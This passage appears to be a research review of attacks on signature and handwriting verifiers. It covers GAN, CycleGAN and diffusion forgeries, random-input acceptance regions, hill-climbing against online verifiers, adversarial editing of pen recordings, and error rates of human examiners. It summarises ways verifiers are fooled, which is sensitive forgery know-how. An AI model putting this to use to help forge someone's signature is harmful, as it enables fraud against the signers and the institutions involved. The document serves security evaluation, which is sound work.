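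The low scores also suggest that many GAN images looked little like signatures. Two clean signature images share a lot of blank paper, and a pair of blank patches scores 1, so the average score for two such images should be well above 0.1. The GAN images therefore probably had marks or haze over much of the page. The researchers suspect the GAN had too little to learn from, because they generated new signatures from a single example.

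### Two ways to accept the wrong image

A classifier with two labels has to put every possible image on one side or the other, including images unlike anything in its training data. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied this problem in systems that recognize people by face, voice, gait or touchscreen gestures. They define the acceptance region as

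A = {x in [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept}

where x is a list of n features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and f is the classifier. If an attacker submits a list of uniformly random numbers, the chance of acceptance is the volume of A.

A classifier can accept a large share of random inputs even if it makes no errors in ordinary tests. In the paper's simplest example, the classifier uses one feature, and all the target's samples are below 0.5 while everyone else's are above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 has false acceptance and false rejection rates of zero, but accepts half of all random inputs. With many features, real samples occupy a tiny part of the feature space, and the classifier can divide the rest almost arbitrarily.

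The researchers tried four kinds of classifier on each of the four types of data. In 9 of the 16 combinations, random features were accepted more often than the equal error rate suggests. One system with an error rate of 3% accepted 78% of them. Random raw inputs, which are more like Ngo's pages of dots, can also be accepted too often, though the effect is smaller in the example the paper highlights, where a system with an equal error rate of 5% accepted 12% of them.

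A convincing forgery and a mark that isn't a signature can both fool a verifier, but for different reasons. Suppose a verifier measures only how shaky a line is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer's genuine signatures score around 0.15 and the forgeries in the training data around 0.55, so the verifier accepts anything below 0.35. A straight line drawn with a ruler scores 0 and passes, though it looks nothing like a signature. A practised forger's attempt scores 0.22 and passes because it resembles the customer's writing. If the verifier accepted only scores within 0.1 of the customer's usual 0.15, it would reject the ruled line but still accept the forgery.

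SigDiffuser, the 2026 verifier that compares each questioned signature with a reference, wrongly accepts some forgeries. Zhang and colleagues examined some of these and found that they shared local features with the reference. The Bengali examples shared the central part of the signature, the Hindi examples the slant of the strokes, and the Chinese examples the free-flowing style. A forger could learn something from these errors about what to imitate. A forger learns nothing about the customer's signature from a verifier's acceptance of random dots, and the dots would be useful only where nobody looks at the image and no simple check rejects a page that is half black.

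Hafemann's curved classifier can reject anything far from all its training signatures, but the classifiers in *Deep Generative Attacks* had no way to do this. Each was also trained on only one customer's signatures and forgeries, so its training included neither other people's ordinary signatures nor random dots. The study didn't test other people's signatures, known as random forgeries, though they would be far easier than random dots to submit without arousing suspicion.

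### A generator with almost 100% success

Amjad, Goeller and colleagues (2024), in *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)*, report much higher success rates. Their system is based on CycleGAN, which uses two generators, one for each direction, to convert images between two types, here genuine and forged signatures. Training penalizes any difference between the original image and the version converted to the other type and back, so the generators have to preserve the image's content.

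Four verifiers accepted 88.75% to 100% of BISGAN's images on three datasets. Images from an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, passed 17.5% to 33.75% of the time. Images from an unmodified CycleGAN passed 35% to 48.75% of the time.

It is unclear how many images these percentages represent. Amjad and colleagues say they generated ten forgeries with each system and that a 60% success rate means 6 images out of 10. But ten images can't produce a rate of 28.75% or 96.25%. Both rates would fit a test of 80 images (23 and 77 acceptances), but two other rates in the paper, 67.75% and 98.5%, would not.

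The verifiers seem to have the same main limitation as Bird's. They labelled images genuine or forged, and the paper describes no reference signature or claimed identity. One of the four is called SigNet-F, the name of Hafemann's network, but the paper cites Dey's SigNet, so the type of verifier is uncertain.

BISGAN also had an advantage that a real attacker might lack, because its discriminators and the verifiers were trained to distinguish genuine from forged signatures on the same datasets. The generator was in effect trained against a substitute for the verifier, and overlapping training data can help an attack transfer. Because CycleGAN starts from an existing signature, an accepted image could be a close copy of a genuine one. On the paper's proposed quality measure, the best version of BISGAN scored much closer to genuine signatures than to forgeries (0.12 against 0.88), but the researchers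 calculated the measure from one randomly chosen image per system.

### Newer generators

Imitating a signature no longer requires a specialized generator. Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT had put the signatures of more than 15 real cartoonists on fake *New Yorker* cartoons, according to The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* (October 2026). Research on how well diffusion models imitate a writer has focused on handwritten words.

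During training, researchers add random noise ε to an image, or to a compressed version of it, and the diffusion model learns to predict that noise. For handwriting, the loss is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(z, style, text)‖²

where z is the noisy image and ε̂ is the model's prediction. The style input comes from samples of the target's writing, and the text input specifies the word. To write a new word, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes what it predicts to be noise.

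Yazbeck, Peer and Fischer (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification*, used a model called DiffusionPen to imitate the handwriting of the 310 writers in the CVL dataset. They then tested whether a network trained on real words could identify the imitated writer from each generated word. In black and white, it was correct 78% of the time, close to its 83% on real words. In greyscale, it was correct 9% of the time, compared with 94% on real words.

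Yazbeck and colleagues think the greyscale network relied partly on the ink and the pen, which DiffusionPen replaced with a generic ink. The black-and-white network had to rely on stroke shapes, which DiffusionPen reproduced well. This matters for signature verification because Bird converted the images to black and white, as did Ngo and colleagues. That removes misleading differences in paper colour, but it may also discard some of the best evidence that a computer made the image.

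In this experiment, DiffusionPen trained on an average of about 260 words from each of the 310 people it later imitated. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting handwriting from imitation, tested a harder case for the attacker, using 161 writers whom the generators had not seen in training. DiffusionPen received five words by the target writer, and two other diffusion generators, One-DM and CONSTANT, received one each. Two networks then matched each generated word to the writer whose real samples were most similar to it.

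| Words tested | Writers to choose from | Imitated or true writer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| CVL, real, black and white | 310 | 83% |
| CVL, DiffusionPen, black and white | 310 | 78% |
| CVL, real, greyscale | 310 | 94% |
| CVL, DiffusionPen, greyscale | 310 | 9% |
| InkShield, real | 161 | 65% to 80% |
| InkShield, One-DM | 161 | 11% to 13% |
| InkShield, CONSTANT | 161 | about 6% |
| InkShield, DiffusionPen | 161 | about 6% |

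DiffusionPen's 6% is far below its 78% in the other study, but unfamiliar writers may not be the reason. Xiong and colleagues used greyscale images, and DiffusionPen did poorly in greyscale even with writers it was trained on. All the results are well above chance, which is 0.3% with 310 writers and 0.6% with 161.

These tests also measure identification, not verification. An identification network always picks one writer, so it may pick the target only because the other writers are even less similar. A verifier could still reject the same word for being too far from the reference. On the other hand, the target was among the five closest writers for 34% to 39% of One-DM's words, and a verifier with a loose threshold might accept many of those even when another writer ranked first.

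Signatures are harder for these generators to produce than ordinary words. *AuthSig* (2025), which proposes a way to watermark scanned signatures, points out that handwriting generators learn from images labelled with their text and assume that each writer has a consistent style. Signatures often have no such labels and vary widely between signings. Many are flourishes with few readable letters, so typed text gives a generator little information about their shape.

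## Do the same weaknesses appear with longer handwriting and recorded pen movements?

Some of the same weaknesses appear with longer handwriting and recorded pen movements, but most of the evidence comes from older verifiers that weren't neural networks. Attacks from 2005 to 2011 got past systems that check pen recordings, with success rates from 49% to more than 90%. There seem to be no published attacks on neural networks that verify the writer of a whole line or page. The closest is the 2026 attack on MarkMatch, which compares single pen marks on ballots. Another 2026 attack, which alters pen recordings, is very effective, but its targets read characters rather than verify who wrote them.

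### What can an attacker change?

A person's signature has roughly the same shape each time, so a verifier can compare two images as wholes. Two handwritten pages by the same person may not share a single sentence, so the verifier has to rely on habits that recur across different words, such as the slant of the letters or the way loops close.

A page also gives the verifier more evidence. Suppose a verifier scores 20 pieces of a page separately and accepts the page if the average is at least 0.5. If each piece of a forged page scores 0.2, an attacker who raises five of them to 0.9 gets an average of only 0.375, and would have to raise nine to pass. But a page has much more ink in which to hide changes.

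In a pen recording, random changes to the positions make the line visibly shaky, but changes to the timing or pressure can leave the drawn shape unchanged. An attacker has to submit a digital recording in place of a live signature to use such changes. Someone who signs on a bank's own pad would have to make the altered movement by hand.

### Editing a pen recording

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, by Tamura, Iwana and Lee, tests an attack on networks that recognize isolated digits, letters and Chinese characters. The attack succeeds if the network misidentifies the character. The results show how an attack on pen recordings can work, but they are not evidence about verification because none of the networks identifies the writer.

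The recordings contain only positions, without times or pressure. Each recording of a digit or letter has 50 points. In each round, the attack deletes one point and inserts another. It stops when the network misclassifies the character or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

To choose the points, the attack estimates how strongly each moment supports the correct answer. Inside the network, A_k(τ) is the strength of pattern k at moment τ. The influence of that moment is

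s(τ) = Σ w_k · A_k(τ)

where the weight w_k is the average slope of the correct character's score with respect to pattern k. If one pattern has strength 2 and weight 0.5, and another has strength 3 and weight −0.2, the influence is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The attack deletes the most influential point, apart from the two ends, and inserts a new one where the influence is lowest.

An inserted point lies halfway between its neighbours, so it doesn't change the drawn line, but deleting a point can. For example, removing the middle point from (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) turns a peak into a flat stroke. The edits also shift the points between them in the list. If the attack deletes point 10 and inserts one after point 30, points 11 to 30 move one place earlier.

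Tamura and colleagues made the edits using one convolutional network, then submitted the results once to three other networks. The table shows the percentage of characters each network read correctly before and after the attack.

| Characters | Network used for the edits | Another convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9 → 25.5 | 98.8 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 70.2 | 98.2 → 68.8 |
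| Capital letters | 98.1 → 15.0 | 97.5 → 61.8 | 97.7 → 60.3 | 95.5 → 65.0 |
| Small letters | 97.1 → 18.4 | 97.7 → 70.5 | 96.5 → 59.7 | 94.8 → 62.0 |
| Chinese characters | 95.0 → 29.2 | 94.8 → 52.5 | 96.5 → 53.6 | 96.3 → 47.9 |

The attack's success rate was 69% to 85% on the network used to make the edits and 28% to 50% on the others, assuming that characters misread before the attack stayed misread. The paper's claim that the attack transferred better to the similar, convolutional network than to the other two designs holds only for the digits. With the Chinese characters, the attack succeeded most often on the Transformer.

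The Carlini-Wagner attack, which the researchers adapted to pen positions, did much better on the network it targeted but usually much worse on others. It cut the targeted network's accuracy on Chinese characters to 0.71%, but the Transformer still read 93.0% of the same altered characters correctly. The attack also hardly transferred in the 2019 signature experiments.

### Does the edited writing still look natural?

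Some characters changed class after a single deletion and insertion, and their edited versions look almost identical to the originals. The paper doesn't give the average number of edits, so it is unclear how typical these characters are.

The researchers also drew the original and edited characters as small images and compared them using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The average score was 0.75 for digits and 0.81 for letters. Six attacks that add noise to the positions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on digits, and their jittery strokes are easy to see. A gentler version of the editing attack, which chose points by the size of the loss gradient, scored 0.85 on digits, but the network still read 65% of the edited digits correctly.

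These images don't show the timing, and no people judged the results. The authors list human evaluation as future work.

Timing could matter more to a verifier than to a character reader. If a pad records points at a fixed rate, such as 100 per second, inserting a midpoint between two points halves the pen's apparent speed over that stretch, and deleting a point roughly doubles it. A verifier that measures speed might treat such changes as signs of another writer. An attacker would have to choose edits that bring the rhythm closer to the target's, which is harder than making a character reader output any wrong character.

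Some current online verifiers use the same general kind of network as this character reader. For example, *SynSig2Vec* (Lai, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-dimensional convolutional network to turn pen recordings of different lengths into fixed-length embeddings. The editing attack could probably be adapted to such a verifier, but its success rate there is unknown.

### Hill-climbing against online signature verifiers

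The 95% success rate that Bird attributes to the Madrid group comes from a line of work that began with *Bayesian Hill-Climbing Attack and Its Application to Signature Verification* (Galbally, Fiérrez-Aguilar and Ortega-Garcia, 2007). Galbally's 2009 thesis, *Vulnerabilities and Attack Protection in Security Systems Based on Biometric Recognition*, describes the target as a feature-based online verifier, which reduces each pen recording to a fixed list of measurements, such as total duration and number of pen lifts. The 95% therefore can't be compared directly with results for networks that process images.

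Basic hill-climbing changes one measurement at a time and keeps only the changes that raise the score (*Security in biometric systems*, 2020). The Bayesian version starts from the distribution of measurements in a separate group of people and uses the returned scores to adapt it to the person under attack. Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2009) describe this method in *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System*, where they apply the same attack to faces.

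Gómez-Barrero, Galbally Herrero and colleagues (2011) used a different search in *Hill-Climbing Attack Based on the Uphill Simplex Algorithm*. This kind of search keeps several guesses at once and moves away from the worst. With only two measurements, it would keep three guesses, which form a triangle. The basic step replaces the worst guess with

x_new = 2c − x_worst

where c is the midpoint of the other two. If the worst guess is (1, 1) and the others are (3, 1) and (3, 3), the midpoint is (3, 2) and the new guess is (5, 3). Further steps stretch or shrink the triangle depending on whether the score improves.

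The researchers tested this attack on the pen recordings of 330 people in MCYT and 400 in BiosecurID. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded. According to the abstract, they needed remarkably few scores, but it doesn't give the number, so it's unclear whether a limit on attempts would have stopped them.

The query attacks on Hafemann's SigNet, by contrast, got at most 3.5% of skilled forgeries accepted. Those attacks had to search among 33,000 pixels, whereas an attack on a feature-based verifier has far fewer numbers to adjust. The verifier's score may also guide the search better. The 2011 paper cites a verifier by Fierrez-Aguilar, Nanni and colleagues (2005) that judges the overall measurements with Parzen windows, a method that in effect places a small hill around each reference and adds up the hills' heights at the point being tested. If the attacked verifier worked in a similar way,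 its score rose gradually as a guess approached the references.

But the 2011 attack produces a list of measurements, not a signature. The attacker has to insert it into the system after the stage that measures the pen movement, and be able to read the scores. A forger at a signature pad can do neither. Producing a pen movement that matches all the measurements would be a separate problem.

Muramatsu (2010), in *Hill-Climbing Attacks and Robust Online Signature Verification Algorithm against Hill-Climbing Attacks*, studied an attacker who uses hill-climbing to prepare artificial forgeries in advance, then submits them to the real verifier. This attack doesn't require repeated access to the verifier. Muramatsu tested six types of these forgeries, but the abstract gives no success rates.

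### Forging a handwritten passphrase

Direct attacks on verifiers of handwriting other than signatures seem to have been tested only in the MarkMatch study and in three studies of passphrases by overlapping teams in 2005 and 2006. A passphrase is a short text that the user chooses and writes to unlock a device or create an encryption key. The verifiers in the passphrase studies used hand-designed measurements, not neural networks.

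*The Effectiveness of Generative Attacks on an Online Handwriting Biometric* (Lopresti and Raim, 2005) describes attacks on a system that turns 24 measurements of a pen recording into 24 whole numbers, all of which must be correct. Lopresti and Raim were the only writers. They wrote four passphrases at least 20 times each, and the system accepted none of their attempts to pass as each other.

The attack instead assembled each passphrase from pen recordings of the target writing other text. Only 5% of these forgeries passed immediately. A computer then tried small changes to the 24 numbers for up to 60 seconds, which raised the success rate to 49%. None of the other person's attempts passed after the same search, even when that person had written the correct passphrase.

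A rough calculation shows why the quality of the first guess matters so much. Wrong numbers were generally off by no more than 2, which leaves four alternatives for each. If k numbers are wrong, and the attacker doesn't know which, the possible corrections number

C(24, k) · 4ᵏ

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 24. This gives about 2.7 million possibilities for four errors and 44 million for five. The computer checked 540,000 per second, or 32 million in a minute, so it could correct nearly any forgery with four errors but not every one with five. The assembled forgeries had an average of 5.9 errors, against 18.6 when the other person wrote the correct passphrase.

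This search assumes that the attacker has a copy of the system, for example on a stolen device, and can test guesses without limit.

The following year, Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose ran a much larger test in *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, with 50 writers and 11,038 samples. They gave the attacker less information, only images of the target's other writing. Four people traced the images to recover a plausible stroke order. Software then joined the traced pieces into the passphrase and estimated the pen's speed from recordings of other people with a similar writing style.

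The estimate works because pen speed depends partly on the shape of the stroke. One of the clues is straightness:

distance between the two ends / length of the path

Each piece's score is the distance between its ends divided by its length, so a straight piece scores 1 and a hook 10 units long whose ends are 4 units apart scores 0.4. The software finds similar pieces of the same letters in the other writers' recordings and uses their speed.

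The table shows equal error rates in percent, first with the original 24 measurements and then with 36 that the researchers selected for security.

| Source of the forgeries | 24 measurements | 36 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people who saw an image | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Untrained people who saw a replay of the movement | 12.8 | 8.2 |
| Software, from images of other writing | 18.6 | 17.2 |
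| Nine selected and briefed forgers | 23.2 | 20.1 |

The verifier accepted the software's forgeries more often than those of untrained people who had watched the passphrase being written, although the software never had an image of the passphrase. The comparison with the nine skilled forgers may understate the software's success, because 60% of the forgers' targets came from the ten writers who were easiest to forge. The rates also come from different verifier settings. At the looser setting, where it accepted 8.6% of untrained people's forgeries, the verifier would have accepted at least 18.6% of the software's.

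Ballard and colleagues caution that their conclusions don't apply directly to signatures, which are more stylized than ordinary handwriting. The attack worked poorly against some writers, perhaps because their pen speeds were far from average.

### Which parts of a page influence a network?

To fool a network that relies on the features document examiners use, a forger would probably have to reproduce those features. A change that means little to an examiner might be enough if the network relies on something else. In *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*, Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025) looked at which parts of a page affect such networks, but they didn't test attacks on them.

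Their verifiers follow the design of Dey's SigNet but use one of three versions of ResNet, a standard image network, to produce the embeddings. Their input is square pieces of handwritten pages in pure black and white. The best version was 90% to 93% accurate on three collections of handwriting, and the worst was 68% to 76% accurate.

One method calculates how much changing each pixel would affect the similarity between the handwriting's embedding and a blank page's. A white-box attacker would calculate similar gradients, but for similarity to the target's handwriting.

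To test the resulting maps, Pundy and colleagues erased the ink in order of its supposed importance, measured how quickly the embedding moved away from the original, and compared this with erasing ink at random. For the verifiers, the maps beat random erasure in 6% to 76% of cases, depending on the network and the collection. When the researchers started with a blank page and first added the ink the maps ranked highest, the maps beat random order in 84% to almost 100% of cases.

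They take the second result as a sign that the networks need little ink to recognize a writer, but the score measures only how often the map beats random order. Random order is also a weak baseline in this test, because it produces scattered dots, while a map that highlights connected areas produces pieces of real strokes. A second type of map, which highlights larger areas, beat random order 90% to 100% of the time when adding ink but only 8% to 35% when erasing it.

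That second method uses the way the networks calculate similarity. Up to a scaling factor, the similarity of two images is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Aₖ(i) · Bₖ(j)

where Aₖ(i) is the strength of pattern k at position i in one image, and Bₖ(j) is its strength at position j in the other. Every position in one image is compared with every position in the other, so a loop at the top left can match one at the bottom right. This helps when the two texts contain different words. It may also give an attacker freedom to add a helpful pattern almost anywhere in the image.

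The evidence that the networks work like examiners comes from two pages. On a page that the networks attributed correctly, the pixel maps often highlighted the same parts of different examples of "y" and "f". On a page that they mostly failed to match with the writer's other pages, the maps showed no such pattern. Examiners also compare repeated letters, so the authors conclude that the networks analyse letters in a similar way. But no examiners took part, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere on the page, so similar letters should produce similar highlights even if the network has learned nothing about how examiners work.

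In some comparisons between pages by the same writer, however, when the researchers selected a point on one letter, the strongest matches were on different letters with a similar curve. One match was on the right-hand part of an "a" that resembled an "e". These networks seem to compare pieces of strokes without necessarily identifying which letter they belong to, whereas an examiner would normally compare an "a" with another "a".

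## Do people notice the forgeries that machines accept?

People would probably notice many of the forgeries that machines accept, but the attack studies offer little direct evidence because they rely on pixel measures and the researchers' own impressions. Most of the evidence about people comes from tests with ordinary forgeries, in which untrained people accepted 6% to 75% of forged signatures. Forensic document examiners, who compare handwriting professionally, accepted between about 0.5% and 8%, although in some tests they reached no conclusion on more than half of the forgeries.

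### What the attack studies offer as evidence

Hafemann and colleagues describe fooling a machine without fooling people as the most prominent trait of adversarial examples. Their own false-acceptance attacks only partly fit that description, because they could see noise in some of the altered forgeries. The example they print is a random forgery with an RMSE of 10.34. It probably looks worse than a typical one, since the average for such forgeries was 6.1 to 6.6.

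The researchers also knew which images they had altered and could look at the originals, which makes a faint haze easier to spot. A bank clerk would see only the altered version.

No outside judges took part in that study, in the later ones by Zhao and colleagues and by Tamura and colleagues, or in *Deep Generative Attacks*. None of the four shows how many of the images that fooled a network would also have fooled a person.

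Pixel measures can't show whether a person would notice a forgery. In these studies, RMSE and SSIM compare an altered image with the same image before it was altered. Someone checking a signature never sees that earlier image and instead relies on a reference signature, which neither measure takes into account. An unaltered random forgery therefore gets a perfect score on both measures, even though anyone with a reference may see at once that another person wrote it.

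RMSE also penalizes changes that people ignore. Suppose that 1,650 of the 33,000 pixels in an image are black ink, and the signature moves sideways until no stroke overlaps its old position. Then 3,300 pixels change completely, and the RMSE is

255 × √(3,300 / 33,000) ≈ 81

Moving a signature slightly can produce an RMSE more than 12 times the average for an attack on a random forgery, but a person still sees the same signature. Erasing the nine-pixel dot over an "i" gives an RMSE of only about 4, yet a reviewer who knows that the customer always dots the letter might notice immediately.

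The size of the image and the paper behind the signature also affect what a person sees. Hafemann's network received images 220 pixels wide. At 300 pixels per inch, the resolution of the CEDAR scans, that covers less than 2 cm, so the network worked from reduced copies of most signatures. A reviewer would probably look at the full-size scan, where the same attack could be easier or harder to see. Many cheques have a printed pattern, which might hide noise that stands out on the blank backgrounds in the experiments.

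### Glancing, comparing and examining

A clerk who glances at a cheque may notice obvious tampering or the wrong name, but can't tell without a reference signature whether the handwriting is the customer's. A reviewer with reference signatures can compare the shapes of the writing. A forensic examiner makes the same comparison more systematically, ideally using the original document.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual examination. The examiner first studies each sample separately, with proper lighting and magnification, to judge whether it is an original, whether it was written freely and naturally, and whether there is enough of it. The examiner then compares the questioned and known writing side by side, notes shared characteristics, and weighs the similarities and differences before choosing a conclusion.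 A second examiner then checks the result.

Suppose someone submits a scan of Alice's illegible signature under Bob's name, with faint noise added that gets a verifier to accept it. The forgery looks fine at a glance because the line is fluent, since Alice wrote it naturally, and the noise is too weak to attract attention.

The clerk then opens Bob's file. His signatures have two tall loops and a long final stroke, while the one on the cheque has a single low loop and stops short. The noise changed the image's embedding without moving any of Alice's strokes, so the clerk spots the forgery immediately when comparing the signatures. A forensic examiner would see the same difference and might have objected even earlier because there was only a scan and no original.

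A careful tracing of Bob's signature could have the opposite result. The clerk might compare the shapes and find that they match, but magnification might reveal a slow, hesitant line.

### How many forged signatures do people accept?

In *Signature Recognition* (2016), Morocho, Proaño and colleagues recruited 500 people without forensic training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of 20 signers, the workers saw four genuine signatures and rated how similar a questioned signature was to them, from 1 to 10. Some of the 160 questioned signatures were genuine and some were forged. The researchers calculated error rates for individual workers and for pooled answers.

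*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001) compares professional examiners with laypeople. Offering some of the laypeople more money than others made no significant difference to their results.

Malik's 2015 thesis, *Automatic Signature Verification*, contains the largest set of examiners' opinions on signatures. It covers the four La Trobe proficiency trials, held between 2001 and 2006. Examiners received printed images of the signatures and could answer that they had reached no conclusion. They returned 136 answer booklets with 18,450 opinions, some of them checked by a second examiner.

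| Judges | Forgeries accepted | Genuine signatures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, individually (Morocho and colleagues) | 38% | 32% |
| Online workers, pooled (Morocho and colleagues) | 24% | 7% |
| Laypeople (*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*) | 6.47% | 26.1% |
| Examiners (*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*) | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| Examiners, all La Trobe trials (Malik) | 4.5% | 0.9% |

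The La Trobe percentages come from adding up the counts for the four trials. The yearly rates vary considerably, with examiners accepting 1.1% of forgeries in 2004 and 7.9% in 2005.

The online workers did worst with forgeries, and pooling their answers helped much less with forgeries than with genuine signatures. If each forgery had fooled a random 38% of people, a majority vote among 100 people would have accepted fewer than 1% of forgeries. The pooled answers still accepted 24%, so a substantial minority of the forgeries probably looked genuine to most people. This is only a rough inference, because the researchers pooled ratings and did not hold a vote. (Their formula averages the workers' error rates, but that would not have lowered the average, so they presumably averaged the ratings themselves.)

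Crowdsourced laypeople did even worse in *On the evaluation of human ratings for signature recognition* (2016), where more than 400 of them judged signatures from the same database, BiosecurID, and accepted 50% to 75% of the forgeries. Their combined ratings still outperformed an automatic verifier that was state-of-the-art at the time. Morocho and colleagues, however, found that a system combining two classifiers, one of them a neural network, outperformed their workers' pooled judgments. The system accepted 5% of forgeries and rejected 3% of genuine signatures, but it was tested on pen recordings from a different database, so the comparison isn't reliable.

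*Off-Line Signature Verification*, a 2006 paper by Coetzer, Herbst and Du Preez, found that the authors' system outperformed a typical person on the same 432 genuine signatures and 333 skilled forgeries from 51 writers.

The laypeople in the 2001 experiment accepted far fewer forgeries than the online workers, but they also rejected about a quarter of the genuine signatures. If one signature in 10,000 were forged, reviewers with the laypeople's error rates would reject about 2,600 genuine signatures for every forgery they encountered, and the examiners would reject about 700. A bank couldn't work with that many false rejections, so it would have to make its reviewers more lenient, which would let more forgeries through. The 6.47% in the table therefore probably understates how many forgeries ordinary bank staff would accept.

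### When examiners can't decide

The La Trobe examiners' low error rate with forgeries depends on their frequent use of the inconclusive option. The table divides their opinions by signature type. A disguised signature is one that a person writes in an unusual way so that they can later deny having signed.

| Signature | Opinions | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3,476 | 94.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
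| Forged | 12,391 | 45.2% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
| Disguised | 2,583 | 28.0% | 24.7% | 47.3% |

(The thesis gives 128 correct opinions on genuine signatures for 2001, but its own totals require 1,628, and the table uses the larger number.)

Examiners were wrong on 9.1% of the forgeries on which they reached a decision. Whether 4.5% or 9.1% is more relevant depends on what happens to the undecided cases. If a bank pays only when an examiner confirms that a signature is genuine, an inconclusive opinion stops the forger. If it pays unless an examiner identifies a forgery, about 55% of these forgeries would have passed.

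Malik's comparison of examiners with automatic verifiers also depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. In the 2006 trial, the examiners' average accuracy was 38.8% and the machines' was 71.7%, but the machines gave a verdict on nearly every signature, while the examiners left more than half undecided. When Malik compared error rates without the inconclusive answers, the examiners outperformed most of the machines. The best examiners scored between 91% and 100% in the four trials. In the 2001 data, Malik found no simple relationship between an examiner's number of errors and either years of experience or time spent on the test.

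Disguised signatures, which Hafemann and colleagues describe as the handwritten counterpart of a false-rejection attack, are difficult for both people and machines. One verifier in the 2006 trial separated genuine signatures from forgeries without error but classified every disguised signature as forged. In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability to distinguish genuine, disguised and simulated signatures*, participants correctly detected disguise only 11% of the time. An earlier experiment by Dyer, Found and Rogers (2008), *Insight Into Forensic Document Examiner Expertise for Discriminating Between Forged and Disguised Signatures*, found that qualified examiners could correctly decide whether one person's signature was forged or disguised, but only eight examiners took part.

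The complexity study also found that examiners were better than 101 novices at judging signatures of medium and high complexity, but not simple ones. A short signature with few turns gives an examiner few features to examine. It may also be easier for a forger or a generator to imitate, so expert review could be least effective for the signatures that are easiest to forge.

### How reliable are examiners with longer handwriting?

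Hicklin and colleagues tested 86 practising examiners on handwriting other than signatures. Each examiner received 100 comparisons over about ten months. A typical comparison had half a page of questioned writing and one to five half-page samples by a known writer. For each comparison, the examiners chose one of five conclusions.

| Conclusion | Different writers | Same writer |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 3.1% | 54.0% |
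| Probably written by the known writer | 4.8% | 34.3% |
| No conclusion | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 47.8% | 2.1% |
| Not written by the known writer | 29.6% | 1.1% |

Nobody in this study tried to imitate anyone else's handwriting, so the samples by different writers resemble random forgeries. To make the comparisons difficult, a computer program and laypeople looked for writers with similar handwriting, and examiners on the research team then removed the easy pairs. Error rates would presumably have been lower for two people chosen at random. The study doesn't show how examiners would do against a skilled imitation.

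Natural similarities in twins' handwriting misled even expert examiners. They wrongly concluded that the same person had definitely written both samples in 8.7% of comparisons between twins, against 2.5% for other pairs of writers. For one pair of twins, 32 of the 48 examiners concluded that the same person had definitely or probably written both samples. Some examiners saw this pair again later, and there were 23 wrong definite conclusions across both rounds. In 19 of those cases, the examiner had rated the comparison "easy" or "very easy", so an examiner's confidence would not have helped identify the errors.

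The errors were also unevenly distributed. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 definite false identifications, while more than half of the participants made none. The overall error rate of 3.1% is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the examiner assigned to a particular document will be.

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that even the average error rate is misleadingly low. Removing the inconclusive answers raises it from 3.1% to 3.6%, and adding the "probably written" errors raises it to 8.2%. Among examiners who completed every assigned comparison, the rate is 9.1%. Kukucka mainly argues that jurors treat definite and qualified conclusions much alike, so a wrong "probably" can do as much harm as a wrong definite conclusion.

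Hicklin and colleagues, in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), respond that examiners use the different levels to express different strengths of conclusion, and that their study also reports rates without inconclusive answers. Both sides use the same data, and a forger's chance of passing depends on the institution's procedure. If the institution requires a definite identification, 3.1% of these different-writer samples would pass. If it also accepts "probably written", 7.9% would pass, and if it accepts anything the examiner doesn't reject, 22.6% would.

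Examiners also seem to be better than laypeople at detecting deliberate imitations of longer handwriting. In *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners*, 19 examiners and 26 laypeople each received six documents by one writer and two questioned documents, each written either by that writer or by an imitator. The examiners made fewer errors in detecting imitations. *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* also found that experts did better than laypeople across the studies it compared.

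Examiners in the La Trobe trials worked from printed images, and those in the main study by Hicklin and colleagues worked from digital ones, so neither study tested how examiners perform with original documents. Hicklin and colleagues offered an optional test with physical documents but abandoned it because too few examiners took part. The originals might have helped with some of the undecided cases, for example by showing where the pen had paused or pressed harder. They might also expose noise that a printer had added around a handwritten signature.

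### Can people recognize machine-made handwriting?

A person might notice that a machine made a piece of handwriting or, separately, that it doesn't match the claimed writer's. A generated signature could have natural lines but the wrong shapes, while a robot could copy the shapes correctly but draw lines that look too smooth. Bird's remarks on the plotters' smooth lines are one researcher's observations and don't measure how often people detect such forgeries.

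Yazbeck and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both used neural networks to measure identification rates for imitated handwriting, so the rates don't show what a person would notice. An examiner might notice the generic ink in Yazbeck's generated words on a colour scan, but couldn't on a black-and-white photocopy.

Machines can reliably detect synthetic pen recordings. *Telling Human and Machine Handwriting Apart* describes a small recurrent network that processes the pen's movement step by step and classifies it as human or synthetic. Its equal error rate averaged 1.4% across several generators and datasets. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 98.3%, which means that about 98% of the time it would rate a randomly chosen human recording as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen synthetic one.

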